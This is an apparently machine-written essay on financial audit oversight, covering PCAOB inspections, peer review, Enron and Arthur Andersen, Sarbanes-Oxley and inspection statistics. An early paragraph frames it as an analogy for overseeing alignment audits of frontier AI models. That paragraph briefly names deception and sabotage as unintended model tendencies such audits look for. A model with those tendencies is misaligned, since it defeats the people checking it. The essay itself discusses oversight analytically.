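# Inspecting the Auditors: PCAOB Inspections, Peer Review and the Case for Overseeing AI Auditors

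## What an audit is and why someone checks the auditor

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they are fairly presented. US law requires companies with publicly held securities, known as issuers, to have an audit every year. Many private companies and charities buy audits too, often because a lender or donor insists on one.

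People who rely on an audit opinion almost never see the work behind it, and few of them could judge that work if they did, so several bodies now judge it for them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, inspects the firms that audit issuers. Firms that audit private companies review one another under rules set by their profession. In Britain, a regulator's Audit Quality Review team inspects the larger audits. These are all forms of second-tier oversight, meaning review of the auditors' work by a body other than the auditor and the audited company.

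The same question now arises for audits of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable in existence at the time. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend, such as deception or sabotage. The public has to take the result largely on trust, and whether a body like the PCAOB could check the auditors is an open question.

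### The opinion and the file behind it

A company's managers prepare its accounts and are responsible for them, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion on those accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, which sets the wording of a clean US audit report, a satisfied auditor writes that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects," the company's financial position, results and cash flows. A misstatement is material if it is big or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. An error of a few thousand dollars at a company with $50 million in revenue would usually not be material.

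An auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are right, which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the standard on auditors' general duties, describes as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". That level has no set percentage. In the audit report, the auditor also states that they examined evidence "on a test basis", meaning by sample. At many larger issuers, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the company's own procedures for preventing and catching errors in its accounts.

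An engagement is one audit of one client for one period. Suppose a company sells pumps to hardware shops and reports $50 million of revenue from 40,000 invoices of roughly equal size. The auditor worries that some of the sales never happened, and decides that $1 million of false revenue, which is 2% of the total or 800 invoices, would be material. The auditor draws 150 invoices at random and compares each one with the customer's order, the shipping record and the payment on the bank statement. If 800 invoices were false, a random sample of 150 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05).

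A smaller sample may be enough if the auditor has other reasons to trust the accounts. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), sets out the basic principles of auditing for much of the world outside the US. Under this standard, audit risk depends on two things: the risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the risk that the auditor's tests fail to find it. Auditors who quantify these risks multiply them. With only 60 invoices, the chance of missing all the false ones rises to about 30%. Suppose, though, that the auditor has also tested the company's billing software, found that it blocks any invoice with no shipping record, and therefore puts the chance of $1 million in false sales at one in six. The audit risk is then one sixth of 30%, which is again 5%.

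The one-in-six figure is a judgement, and IFAC treats it as one, because nobody can measure it precisely. It also depends entirely on the software test, so if the auditor did that test badly, 60 invoices were too few.

The auditor records this work in the audit file, also called the workpapers. For the pump company, the file should show which invoices the auditor picked and how, what documents the auditor compared them with, what didn't match, and what the auditor concluded. If an invoice is dated December but the pumps left the warehouse on January 3, a later reader should be able to tell whether the auditor dismissed this as a slip or investigated further. PCAOB standards set detailed rules for what the file must contain and treat it as the basis for reviewing the quality of an audit. Investors never see the file, only the audit report, whose wording is mostly standard.

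### Why a bad audit looks like a good one

Now suppose the pump company's accounts are correct. One auditor tests 150 invoices with care, while another tests none, copies last year's file and changes the dates. Both issue the same report in nearly the same words. Because the accounts are correct, no investor loses money and nobody has a reason to check either audit.

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after paying for it, as with some car repairs. In *Audit failures*, Defond and Zhang (2025) classify audits as credence goods and argue that the public has trouble assessing them unless the audited company fails financially, which makes it hard for markets or regulators to reward good work.

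In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud. The SEC found that staff had copied workpapers from earlier engagements, changed the dates and passed them off as current, CFO Dive reported. The SEC counted more than 1,500 company filings that included substandard audits and reviews by the firm. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and to stop practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

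The market rewarded BF Borgers. According to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*, low fees helped the firm grow from 80 issuer clients in 2019 to 173 by January 2024. That doesn't prove the clients were fooled, since some may have wanted a cheap signature. But in that case the investors, for whom the audit opinion is written, couldn't tell how good the audit was.

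Even when accounts turn out to be wrong, often years later, the discovery is weak evidence about the audit. Under the principles in IFAC's standard, a misstatement found later does not by itself show that the auditor broke the rules, because a properly performed audit can miss things. In the pump example, it would do so one time in twenty through sampling luck alone. Auditors have an obvious interest in this principle, and SEC staff expressed concern in the statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* about auditors who dwell on the limits of their responsibility for finding fraud. The principle still seems right, because whether the auditor did the job depends on the tests the auditor ran and the evidence they produced, and an outsider who reads about a scandal in the newspaper doesn't know what those were.

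### Who pays the auditor

Auditors' incentives do not obviously make up for this. Under the usual arrangement, known as "auditee pays", the audited party chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Defond and Zhang conjecture that audit failures keep happening mainly because auditors, who are supposed to serve the public, can be hired and fired by the managers they monitor. At US listed companies, an audit committee of independent directors formally holds this power, which reduces managers' influence, but the company still pays the fee. Auditors also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but only if someone discovers that an audit was poor.

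Some of the best evidence on the conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, as measured by these visits.

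Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant below the legal limit. For particulates, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants in violation when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangement made a false report of compliance 80% less likely, and the plants then polluted less. The same auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully where the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

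It is unclear how much of this carries over to company accounts. The four changes were made together, so Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effect of who paid from the effect of the repeat visits. The Gujarat market was also working very badly, with audits often sold for less than it cost to take the readings. The repeat visits have no easy counterpart in accounting, because a second team can retest the same chimney two weeks later but cannot go back and count last December's inventory.

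### Accounts, evidence and the firm's own checks

A second-tier body might try to establish whether the accounts were correct. Users of an audit care about this accuracy, and Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that it is what audit quality should mean. They studied how audit committee members weigh the features of an auditor. The members gave the most weight to accuracy, closely followed by the quality of the auditor's communications, and less to the auditor's experience, quality controls or record in regulatory inspections.

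It is sensible to want this, but a reviewer would have to return to the company and redo much of the audit to get it. PCAOB inspectors cannot do that because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, they can interview the audit team, but their information about the company comes only from the records the auditor kept and what the company has published.

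Inspectors can examine whether the auditor had enough relevant and reliable evidence to support the opinion on the day it was signed. When the evidence was inadequate, the PCAOB records a Part I.A deficiency, named after the part of the inspection report where such findings appear.

Besides individual engagements, reviewers can examine the firm's system of quality control, which consists of its policies and checks for hiring, independence, client acceptance, supervision and monitoring. PCAOB inspectors may interview the firm's leaders, read partners' personnel files and ask whether pay and promotion reward audit quality or sales. This broader review is useful because inspectors can read only a few of a large firm's audit files each year, and a fault in how the firm trains or pays its people may affect every audit.

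It is easy to run the accounts and the evidence together. The pump company shows how they come apart.

| | Enough evidence in the file | Too little evidence in the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts correct** | The auditor tests 150 invoices and all are genuine | The auditor tests none, but the sales were genuine anyway |
| **Accounts wrong** | The auditor tests 150 invoices, but managers have forged the shipping records | The auditor tests none, and 800 sales were false |

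Inspectors find many audits in which the auditor did too little work to support an opinion that may still be correct. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), covering one of the four largest accounting firms, 8 of the 64 audits that inspectors reviewed had Part I.A deficiencies. The PCAOB classed none of the eight as having an incorrect opinion. One client, an industrial company, sold under contracts that bundled several obligations, and had to estimate how much of the price to assign to each. KPMG had done nothing to test how the company made that split. At a consumer goods company, KPMG had not tested any controls over whether certain inventory existed. The split may have been reasonable and the goods may all have been in the warehouse, but KPMG hadn't done enough to know.

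Most cases in the bottom left corner involve fraud. Under *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, auditors rarely have to authenticate documents and aren't expected to be experts at it. Managers might alter shipping documents, or a customer who is in on the scheme might confirm a sale that never took place. An auditor can then do everything the standards require and still be persuaded by false evidence.

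Restatements that follow inspections are weak evidence of how often deficient audits hide wrong accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, found that of 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, only one led the company to restate its accounts (correct and reissue them). The Center is right that a deficiency in an audit is not a misstatement in the accounts. But inspectors without access to a company's books can seldom show that its accounts are wrong, so the figure of one in 312 includes only errors that came out through inspection and leaves out any that stayed hidden.

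The case of BF Borgers suggests what other people may find when they check an auditor's work. After the firm closed, its clients had to find new auditors, and Jenkins (2025) reports that former clients were associated with 41 of the 479 restatements that US companies disclosed in 2024. We can't calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many of the old accounts new auditors re-examined. Some of the accounts behind the firm's worthless audits were clearly wrong, but nobody knows how many were sound.

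Judging a firm by a bad engagement also requires care. Three of the eight deficient KPMG audits were the firm's first for that client. That might be chance, or the firm might be taking on new clients faster than its staff can get to know them. The PCAOB warns readers not to infer a fault in a firm's system of quality control from any combination of deficient audits. It puts its criticisms of that system in a separate part of the inspection report, which by law stays confidential for at least a year.

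## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the law that created the PCAOB

Before 2002, American accountants oversaw auditors themselves. They set up this system in 1977, while the Senate was holding hearings on whether the government should regulate the profession. The Penn Central railroad had gone bankrupt, and companies had hidden bribes to foreign officials from their auditors. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' national association, offered peer review, in which audit firms review one another, as an alternative to a new law.

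Firms with issuer clients joined the SEC Practice Section, which was part of the AICPA, not the SEC. Every three years, each member hired another firm to examine its system of quality control and a sample of its audits. A five-member Public Oversight Board (POB), also created by the AICPA, oversaw the reviews. The section's roughly 1,200 member firms audited about 17,000 companies, according to the POB's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

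### How the firms reviewed one another

Charles Bowsher, the POB's last chairman, told the Senate in March 2002 that the early peer reviews had substantially improved quality control at large and small firms. By then, though, he wanted Congress to replace the whole system.

One problem with peer review was that firms hired and paid their own reviewers, just as companies hire and pay their own auditors. The largest firms also tended to hire each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 1998 and 2001, and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young. John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see this as "mutual back scratching". In 2000 a panel appointed by the POB recommended that reviewers treat the POB as their client, but the AICPA committee in charge of peer review refused.

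CNN Money (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, described an SEC staff report on reviews of the five largest firms, which the agency had reportedly dropped. The staff had found what they considered major mistakes, which were often ignored in the final assessments.

Reviewers also normally skipped any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they missed many of the audits most likely to be bad. Disciplinary cases waited for lawsuits to finish too, sometimes for years. Besides self-protection, the profession had a legal reason for this delay. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), pointed out in *The Accounting Profession* (2002) that the profession had no legal power to keep its investigations confidential. Anything an investigator wrote down might therefore help the people suing the firm.

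The penalties were light. Harold Y. Spector, CPA, a small firm, failed its review in 1999 and did not make the changes it had agreed to. In December 2001 the SEC Practice Section voted to expel the firm and to announce the expulsion in an AICPA newsletter. A voluntary association could do little more, since only state boards could take away an accountant's licence.

The firms also controlled the POB's money. In December 1999 the SEC asked the POB to check whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. Two weeks after the POB agreed, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations. In May 2000 the SEC Practice Section told the POB that it would not pay for the checks. The SEC and the five largest firms then agreed on narrower checks, but in January 2002 the POB was still waiting for documents it had requested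 the previous July.

The POB's new charter in 2001 capped its regular budget at $5.2 million a year. The cap probably did little harm by itself, since GAO found it was more than 50% above the POB's recurring spending. The refusal to pay in 2000 did much more harm, because it stopped an inquiry that the firms did not want.

### Andersen at Enron

Enron was a Houston energy trading company and one of Andersen's largest clients. Andersen earned about $1 million a week from it in audit and consulting fees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). For 2000, Enron disclosed fees of $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

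This mix was not unusual. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), the report on the bill that became the new law, includes SEC figures on the five largest firms. Management consulting grew from 22% of their average revenue in 1988 to 50% in 1999, while accounting and auditing fell from 55% to 31%. An auditor who upset Enron's managers risked losing the consulting work as well as the audit.

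Much of Enron's false accounting involved special-purpose entities, which are companies set up for a narrow task such as holding one asset. Suppose such an entity bought a power plant from Enron for $100 million, using $97 million of borrowed money and $3 million from an outside investor. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could record a sale and leave the entity's debt off its balance sheet if the outsider controlled the entity and had at least 3% of its capital at risk. If Enron had secretly backed the outsider's $3 million, that money was not at risk, and Enron should have included the entity's debt in its accounts.

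Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that Enron had withheld information about the funding of an entity called Chewco, but admitted that the audit team had misjudged another entity. If he was right, Enron deceived Andersen in only one of the two cases.

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day. In November Enron restated its accounts for 1997 to 2000, and in early December it filed for bankruptcy.

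Andersen's Houston staff, meanwhile, had been shredding Enron papers and deleting emails. Federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice, and an SEC memo of May 2002 summarises the accusation. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies nearly three years earlier.

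### Deloitte's clean report on Andersen

Andersen passed its peer review after Enron collapsed, not shortly before, as people sometimes say. CNN Money dated the review to August 31, 2001, but that was the end of the year that Deloitte was examining.

Deloitte was less than a week from presenting its findings when Enron announced the restatement. Its reviewers had not selected Andersen's Houston office, which was mainly responsible for the Enron audit. They then added a sample of Houston engagements and looked at how Andersen handled special-purpose entities there and in three other offices. They did not look at the Enron audits, because investors were suing over them. The POB's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result.

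Andersen announced that result at the start of January 2002, a month after the bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that, according to the firm, Deloitte had reviewed 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. Andersen called the review "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history."

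The opinion was "unmodified", meaning clean, but Deloitte did make some criticisms. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that they concerned the documentation of certain procedures, communication with audit committees, and the letters in which a client's managers confirm what they have told the auditor.

Andersen had also paid $7 million in June 2001 to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, and in June 2002 another of its clients, WorldCom, turned out to have false accounts. One bad audit would not prove that Deloitte was wrong about Andersen's controls, and the Public Oversight Board stressed that a clean peer review gave no assurance about any single engagement. But with three such failures at one firm, it is hard to believe that the controls were sound. Deloitte's reviewers may have done everything the peer review rules required, but those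 rules let them judge Andersen without opening the Enron audit file.

### From Enron to a new law

In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private oversight body. He had discussed the plan with the AICPA and the largest firms but not with the POB, which voted to dissolve itself three days after the proposal. Bowsher compared the vote to an auditor resigning from a client. By July the SEC was citing "the ineffectiveness of the Public Oversight Board" in the Federal Register (2002) as one reason for its proposal.

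The Senate Banking Committee approved a stronger bill by 17 votes to 4 on June 18. A week later WorldCom, a telecommunications company, announced that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which made its profits look much larger. Resistance to the bill then collapsed, and the Senate passed it 97–0 in July. Only three members of the House voted against the final text. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on July 30.

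Title I of the Act creates the PCAOB. Most of its provisions deal with something that had gone wrong under the POB.

The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, and its staff are not federal employees. This let it pay salaries competitive with those at accounting firms, which the Senate Banking Committee considered essential for attracting experienced people. But its powers come from Congress, so the firms can't negotiate them as they had negotiated the POB's charter. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, planned to count the board's spending as federal even though the board was private, because it would control who could audit public companies.

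The PCAOB has five full-time members, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants. If one of these two is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. Two accountants bring knowledge of the work without forming a majority. Members may not take money from audit firms, apart from fixed retirement payments. Two of the POB's five members in 2001 had once been partners at large audit firms, and Bowsher had spent ten years as a partner at Andersen itself. These ties made the POB look less independent, though there is no sign that they softened its oversight.

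Any firm, including a foreign one, must register with the PCAOB before it may audit an issuer. The committee called registration the "linchpin" of the board's authority. To register, a firm must agree to provide documents and testimony when the board asks, and must get the same agreement from its staff. A firm that breaks the agreement can lose its registration and, with it, all its issuer clients. The amended *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* also applies this system to auditors of securities brokers and dealers, whom Congress added in 2010.

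Before the PCAOB, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board wrote the rules for audits. The PCAOB may adopt rules that accountants propose, but it can change or reject them. It can also fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing issuers. The fines pay for accounting scholarships, so the PCAOB has no financial reason to impose large fines. Its investigations are confidential, so it doesn't have to wait for lawsuits to finish, as the AICPA did. Congress also allowed PCAOB inspectors to review audits that are the subject of a lawsuit, which would have included Enron's.

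Issuers fund most of the PCAOB's budget through a fee required by law and divided among them roughly by market value. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which cover the cost of processing their paperwork. If this arrangement had existed in 2000, the firms could not have stopped the independence checks by refusing to pay.

**Control by the SEC.** The SEC appoints the board's members after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary. It approves the budget and almost all the rules, and it can reduce, cancel or increase a penalty. The committee wanted this oversight to protect firms from unfair treatment and keep the board's policies in line with securities law. It largely copied the SEC's existing oversight of the body that regulated stockbrokers. The POB had suggested a more independent design, in which only a two-thirds vote of the new board could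 remove a member.

Congress let companies keep paying for their own audits. The committee acknowledged "arguably an inherent conflict" in this arrangement, but considered auditors' consulting work the more serious problem. The Act therefore bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and puts the company's audit committee, rather than its managers, in charge of hiring the auditor.

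### The objections in 2002

Two Republican senators, Phil Gramm and Mike Enzi, set out their objections alongside the committee's report. Gramm voted against the bill in committee, while Enzi, a former accountant, had helped shape it and voted for it.

Gramm's main complaint was cost, especially for small companies. Many of them bought several services from their auditor, and under the consulting ban they would have to hire a second firm or seek an exemption case by case. His example, "Joe Green and Son Motor Repair of Texarkana", was a poor one because the bill covered only public companies, but many public companies are small too.

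CBO in effect replied that oversight would cost little more than the profession already spent on it. It expected the new board and the body that writes accounting rules to cost about $80 million a year together. That averages about $4,700 for each of 17,000 companies, and small companies would pay much less. The estimate now looks far too low. The PCAOB alone had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, though it also does more than the bodies it replaced. The bigger expense for many companies came from another part of the Act, which requires managers and auditors to assess internal controls, and CBO had said it could not estimate that cost.

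Enzi feared that the risk of lawsuits would drive small firms out of auditing public companies, and that a board with a non-accountant majority would write poor standards. The committee had partly addressed these concerns. The bill required annual inspections only for firms with more than 100 issuer clients, and at least one every three years for the rest. Practising accountants could also draft standards and advise the board. This seems a reasonable compromise, since auditors know the work best but also benefit from standards that are easy to meet.

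Critics also argued that the new board would duplicate existing work. The SEC could already punish auditors, state boards licensed them, and Gramm thought that the SEC and the stock exchanges had begun substantial reforms. Supporters replied that the existing system was a muddle of overlapping committees, which the new board would replace. They were right about the AICPA's committees. But the Act leaves the SEC's powers over auditors intact, so the SEC and the PCAOB can still pursue the same firm for the same audit. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC.

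Gramm also worried about political interference, and wanted the board rather than Congress to decide what counts as a conflict of interest. The first appointments showed that politics could enter through the SEC too. John Biggs, a former POB member who supported strict reform, was an early favourite for chairman. In October 2002 the SEC's commissioners voted 3–2 for William Webster, a former FBI director, instead. It then emerged that Webster had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud, and that Pitt had known this and not told the other commissioners. Webster and Pitt both resigned within weeks.

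### Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB

Gramm's last objection was that constitutional experts had doubts about how the board would be appointed and what powers it would have. In 2006 Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada audit firm, and the Free Enterprise Fund, a non-profit group to which it belonged, sued on those grounds to have the board declared unconstitutional. The PCAOB had criticised the firm in an inspection report and was investigating it.

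Their main argument concerned who could dismiss the board's members. Under the Act, the SEC could remove a member only for good cause. It had to hold a hearing and find that the member had wilfully broken the law, wilfully abused their authority, or failed without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules. The Supreme Court accepted, as both sides did, that the president could remove an SEC commissioner only for serious misconduct or neglect. So a president who thought a board member was doing a bad job could not dismiss the member, and could not dismiss the commissioners for deciding in good faith that there was no good cause.

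In June 2010 the Court ruled 5–4 that these two layers of protection were unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that they left the president unable to hold the board accountable for how it used executive power. The board's private legal form made no difference, because both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

The Court rejected the challenge to the SEC's power to appoint the PCAOB's members and struck out only the limits on removing them. The PCAOB continued to operate with the same powers, but the SEC could now dismiss any member without giving a reason.

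Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the power to remove members at will added little to the SEC's existing control over the board's rules, budget and penalties. This is a fair point about the board as an institution, but dismissal is a much more direct threat to an individual member, who might otherwise have outlasted the sitting commissioners. In June 2021, less than five months after President Biden took office, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, and announced that it would seek candidates for all five seats. Under the original Act, the SEC would have had to prove misconduct at a hearing before removing him.

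## How a PCAOB inspection runs, from selection to public report

Inspections are by far the largest part of the PCAOB's work, and most of its staff work on them. Section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets out the main steps for inspecting registered public accounting firms, and the board's rules fill in the details.

The process is slow. In 2025 inspectors reviewed PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the four largest firms, looking mostly at its audits of 2024 accounts. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) came out in August 2026, and the board might not finish dealing with any criticisms of the firm's quality control until 2030.

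### Choosing the firms and the audits

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year, instead of at least every three years, if it regularly audits more than 100 issuers. Only six firms do, according to George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The four largest of these firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the listed market's value. The board can change the schedule by rule, or hold a special inspection on its own initiative or at the SEC's request.

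Foreign governments can keep inspectors out. Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the SEC must ban US trading in a company's securities if a foreign government's position prevents the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for two years in a row. The limit was three years until Congress shortened it in 2022. Congress clearly had China in mind, because a related provision makes the affected foreign companies name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards.

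The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors pick. At PwC, they reviewed 64 audits. They chose 48 for risks such as a higher chance of material misstatement, and 12 at random so that the firm couldn't predict every choice. A separate "target team" picked the other four to study current concerns, including audit work that PwC had sent to offshore service centres. PwC told the PCAOB that 71 issuers made up about 4% of its issuer audits, which implies a total of roughly 1,600 to 2,000. The inspectors therefore reviewed 3% or 4% of them.

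Inspectors also review only part of each audit. They concentrate on areas that are complex, that are more likely to contain a material misstatement, or that auditors have often handled badly. They reviewed revenue in 49 of the 64 PwC audits and business acquisitions, the next most common area, in 15. Inspectors often choose areas that depend on estimates, such as the value of an acquired oil field, because a manager's optimistic assumption can change the accounts without anyone forging a document.

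Inspectors pick some areas to be unpredictable, but an auditor at PwC could safely have expected them to review revenue. The PCAOB also announces some of its priorities in advance. For 2025, it said it would focus on the finance, real estate and information technology industries.

### From the audit file to the comment form

For each area they have chosen, the inspectors read the audit file and interview the people who did the work. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still see a problem, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm can answer in writing. PCAOB staff then evaluate whether the problem belongs in the inspection report, as the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains.

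This is often less hostile than it sounds. Morris's *The Sarbanes Oxley Privilege For Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials* describes several informal rounds of comments, after which firms often agree to change how they audit. But a firm that expects to contest the findings has reason to object at this stage. King & Spalding, a law firm that represents accounting firms, advises them in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) to dispute the comment form so that their later objections rest on a consistent record.

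One of PwC's six audits with Part I.A deficiencies shows what inspectors look for. The PCAOB calls the client "Issuer D" and lists it as a financial company. It was probably an insurer, because the finding concerns revenue and unearned premiums, which are payments for cover that the insurer has not yet provided.

Issuer D had amended some of its contracts with customers. To test the revenue, PwC's team selected some of the amendments and checked the customers' payments. Every payment it checked had arrived before the related amendment took effect. The team did not evaluate whether these payments were for services under the amended contracts.

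Suppose an amendment adds $100,000 of services from April 1, and the company records that amount as revenue. The auditor finds a $100,000 payment from the customer on March 10. The customer may have been paying in advance for the new services or settling an old bill. If it was settling an old bill, the payment is not evidence of the new revenue. The auditor could probably find out which by checking the invoice the customer was paying.

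Early payment is normal in insurance, so Issuer D's revenue may well have been correct. Still, an auditor should notice when every payment in a test has the wrong date, and the PCAOB was right to treat this as missing evidence. PwC had also failed to test any controls over the accuracy of certain contract terms, so it could not rely on those controls instead.

The comment form and PwC's answer to it are confidential. The PCAOB attached the firm's formal response to the inspection report but withheld part of it at PwC's request. If PwC contested the finding, it did not persuade the board, which kept the finding in the report.

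### Two chances to challenge a finding

The PCAOB sends the firm a draft report, and the firm has 30 days to respond. The board can change any of its staff's findings at this stage, whether the staff got a fact wrong or read a standard too harshly.

The firm's response becomes part of the final report. If the firm asks, the board routinely withholds any passage in the response about a point the board has dropped from the draft report or corrected. This is fair to the firm, since publishing its defence would also reveal the withdrawn accusation. But readers can't tell whether the draft contained many more findings than the final report.

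A firm that still disagrees can ask the SEC for a review under Rule 140, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It must ask within 30 days of receiving the final report. The SEC then has 30 days to decide whether to take the case and, if it does, another 75 days to rule on it. The process can take 135 days, or longer if the SEC extends the last period for good cause. Meanwhile, the PCAOB normally has to keep the disputed passages out of the public report.

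The SEC asks whether the board's finding was "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the purposes of the Act. US courts generally use the "arbitrary and capricious" test when reviewing government agencies' decisions. The test is hard for a firm to meet, because the SEC can disagree with a finding and still let it stand if the board had a reasonable basis for it. In the Federal Register, the SEC argued that a demanding test would encourage firms to raise their concerns fully with the PCAOB first.

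The SEC lets its chief accountant decide these cases, and no court can review the result. The decision is confidential unless the SEC chooses otherwise. It settles only what the PCAOB may publish, so a firm that wins could still face an investigation over the same audit.

Outsiders have to guess the outcome from the redactions. Brasseur (2024) reported in Compliance Week that KPMG's report for 2022 first appeared with more than two dozen passages blacked out, and later in full. The SEC may have rejected KPMG's objections or told the board to reword the findings. In another case, the PCAOB reissued a report on Mancera, a Mexican firm, with the missing text labeled as redacted under the rule instead of "pending" a review. King & Spalding read this as a sign that Mancera had won.

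The law firm King & Spalding says "there has never been a better time" for such challenges, because the new leaders of the SEC and the PCAOB want less aggressive inspections. The firm sells help with challenges, so it has an interest in saying this, and two SEC officials called the test a "high hurdle" in May 2026. But at least one challenge seems to have succeeded. The PCAOB has since announced that it updated one report because of an SEC determination under Rule 140.

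King & Spalding also suggest that firms that win at the SEC ask it to have the redaction marks removed, so that clients won't ask what was there. A firm that inspectors wrongly criticised can fairly object to the marks, but without them the public couldn't tell how often the SEC overrules the PCAOB.

### What the report contains

The PCAOB published its 2025 reports on all six firms it inspects annually on August 13, 2026, although PwC's report is dated June 12. Each report has the same parts.

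| Part | What it covers | PwC's 2025 inspection |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits where the PCAOB believes that the firm, when it issued its audit report, did not have sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion on the accounts, on internal control, or on both | 6 of the 64 audits |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules, except those on independence | Among others, PwC filed inaccurate information about other participating firms in 4 of 61 audits |
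| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence from clients | Inspectors found 3 and PwC reported 132 |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's system of quality control, and potential defects in it | Not public |

The figures for Part I.C show how much the PCAOB relies on firms to check themselves. Of the 132 apparent breaches PwC reported for one 12-month period, 74 were investments in companies it audited. PwC itself decided that none of the 132 had impaired its objectivity in the audits it led, and the PCAOB has not evaluated why the breaches happened. But the PCAOB is right to warn against ranking firms by these numbers, because a firm that searches harder will find more breaches.

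Within Part I.A, the PCAOB sorts audits into those with an incorrect opinion, those with several deficiencies and those with just one. It classed four of PwC's six as having several deficiencies, two as having one and none as having an incorrect opinion. Even so, one of those six companies had materially wrong accounts, so the "incorrect opinion" label doesn't cover every such case.

That company, Issuer A, had convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares. It listed the debt as long-term, which broke accounting rules and could mislead investors about how soon the company might have to repay. PwC missed the error. The company later found it and restated its accounts, and PwC reissued its audit report. The PCAOB did not count this as an incorrect opinion because the company had acted independently of the inspection.

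The public sees only part of what inspectors find. According to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, the board decided early on to publish only the most serious categories of deficiency. The reports also omit the names of the audited companies, and the industry if it would identify a company. A shareholder of Issuer D therefore can't tell from the report that the finding concerns their company.

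### What 6 out of 64 means

Inspectors found deficiencies in six of PwC's 64 inspected audits, or 9.4%. If they had drawn all 64 at random, the exact 95% confidence interval for PwC's true deficiency rate would run from 3.5% to 19.3%. At a true rate of 3.5%, a random sample of 64 would have a 2.5% chance of including six or more deficient audits, and at 19.3% it would have the same chance of including six or fewer.

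Even a random sample of this size couldn't reliably distinguish a firm that falls short in one of every 25 audits from a firm that falls short in one of every six.

The real sample was not random, so the interval doesn't apply to PwC's audits as a whole. Inspectors picked three-quarters of the 64 because they looked risky, and five of the six deficient audits came from that group. The sixth was either one of the 12 random picks or one of the target team's four, so at most one random pick was deficient. One out of 12 gives an interval from 0.2% to 38%, which is too wide to be of much use.

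In PwC's last three inspections, from 2023 to 2025, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 20 of the 139 audits they picked for risk (14%) and in 6 of the other 46 (13%). These results give little support for the idea that PwC's other audits are much better than the risky ones, though the numbers are too small to rule out a real difference. The 46 also include 12 that the target team chose for its own reasons, and inspectors may look at the riskiest areas of an audit even when they picked it at random.

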